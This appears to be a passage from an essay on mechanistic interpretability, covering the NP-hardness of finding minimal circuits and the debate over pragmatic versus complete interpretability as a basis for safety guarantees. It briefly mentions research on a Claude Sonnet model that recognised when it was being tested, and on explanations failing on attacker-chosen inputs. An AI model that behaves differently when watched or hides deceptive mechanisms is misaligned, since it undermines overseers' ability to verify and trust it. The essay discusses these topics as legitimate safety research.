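One compromise is to look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the whole behaviour. At least one sufficient circuit always exists, because the entire network reproduces its own behaviour. The difficulty is finding a smaller one. Adolfi and colleagues distinguish a minimal circuit, which fails if any part is removed, from a minimum circuit, which has the fewest neurons of any sufficient circuit. Suppose one neuron can produce a behaviour alone, and so can a separate group of three neurons that depend on one another. The group is minimal because it fails if any of the three is removed, but the minimum circuit is the single neuron.

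They prove that many versions of the search are NP-hard, even for a single input. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and finding one would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none so far. Some versions are harder still. A researcher can check a circuit proposed for one input by running it once, but a global circuit must work for every input.

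Adolfi and colleagues show that many of the problems remain hard even when a nearly smallest circuit is acceptable, whether that means coming within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum or within a chosen factor of it. The problems aren't necessarily easier for shallow networks either, although that result depends on a further conjecture that is less secure than the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

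These results concern the worst case in networks of ordinary neurons, and trained networks may be easier cases. Adolfi and colleagues think experience suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. Either way, researchers who report a small circuit usually haven't shown that no smaller one exists.

They also identify a more modest goal that is easy to compute. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to make the circuit fail if removed. To find such a circuit, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and use binary search to find a point where deleting all the neurons up to it preserves the behaviour, but deleting the next one as well breaks it. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit gives the researcher one reliable point of control, but it may still contain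 many useless neurons, so it doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

### The dispute over the goal

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject complete mechanistic explanation as a goal. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be compressed by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They also warn that compression loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those cases.

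Some researchers prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. One reason is that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

The network that adds modulo 113 shows that a long list of weights can have a short explanation. It also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because anyone who has the formula no longer needs the network. A language model that has learned millions of unrelated facts is unlikely to have such a formula. The weaker part of their argument is the requirement that an explanation fit in a paragraph. No engineer can keep the whole design of an airliner in mind, but the design is complete and engineers can look up any part of it.

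Williams and colleagues answer the accompanying charge of reductionism by pointing out that mechanisms exist at many levels, so looking for them doesn't commit anyone to starting with single neurons. They are right, but their reply doesn't address the rare cases, which a high-level account may leave out even more easily than a detailed one.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave up the goal of complete understanding, though not the study of mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team now measures its progress using proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when researchers were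 testing it. Adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

Nanda had explained the change of mind earlier that year, in remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because models are too messy, and that there was no realistic prospect of interpretability providing the robust guarantees some people want from it. Nanda still thought that partial understanding had already proved useful for safety.

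*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that this position is appealing but objects to judging success by a chosen downstream metric. In the Llama carry example, someone whose proxy task was to change the model's sums by 10 would have counted the parasite feature as a success without learning anything true about how Llama adds. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. That is a good reason for some researchers to pursue understanding for its own sake, but it doesn't show that complete explanations of large models are possible.

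The strongest reason to want near-complete explanations is to support claims about what a model will *never* do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that guarantees for critical systems may require much more precise explanations than steering does. If a model answers a billion requests a day and an explanation covers 99.99% of them, 100,000 requests a day fall outside it. These are unlikely to be a random sample of all requests. For example, the attribution graph failed on the garbled request for a password-stealing program, which is the kind of input an attacker would choose.

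Nanda's scepticism about guarantees is consistent with this argument. If a guarantee needs a near-complete explanation and nobody can produce one, researchers should stop promising guarantees, whatever they think of the research. Other safety claims need a much less complete explanation. Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users by finding and testing a single one, but to show that it contains none, they have to account for everything that could act as one.

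They might not have to explain the whole model, however. They could guarantee that a model won't show a particular behaviour, while leaving most of the model unexplained, if they proved that the unexplained parts could not produce that behaviour even in the worst case. Gross and colleagues did something similar for average accuracy in one-layer transformers, although small unexplained errors quickly weakened the result. Nobody has done this for a model that people use.
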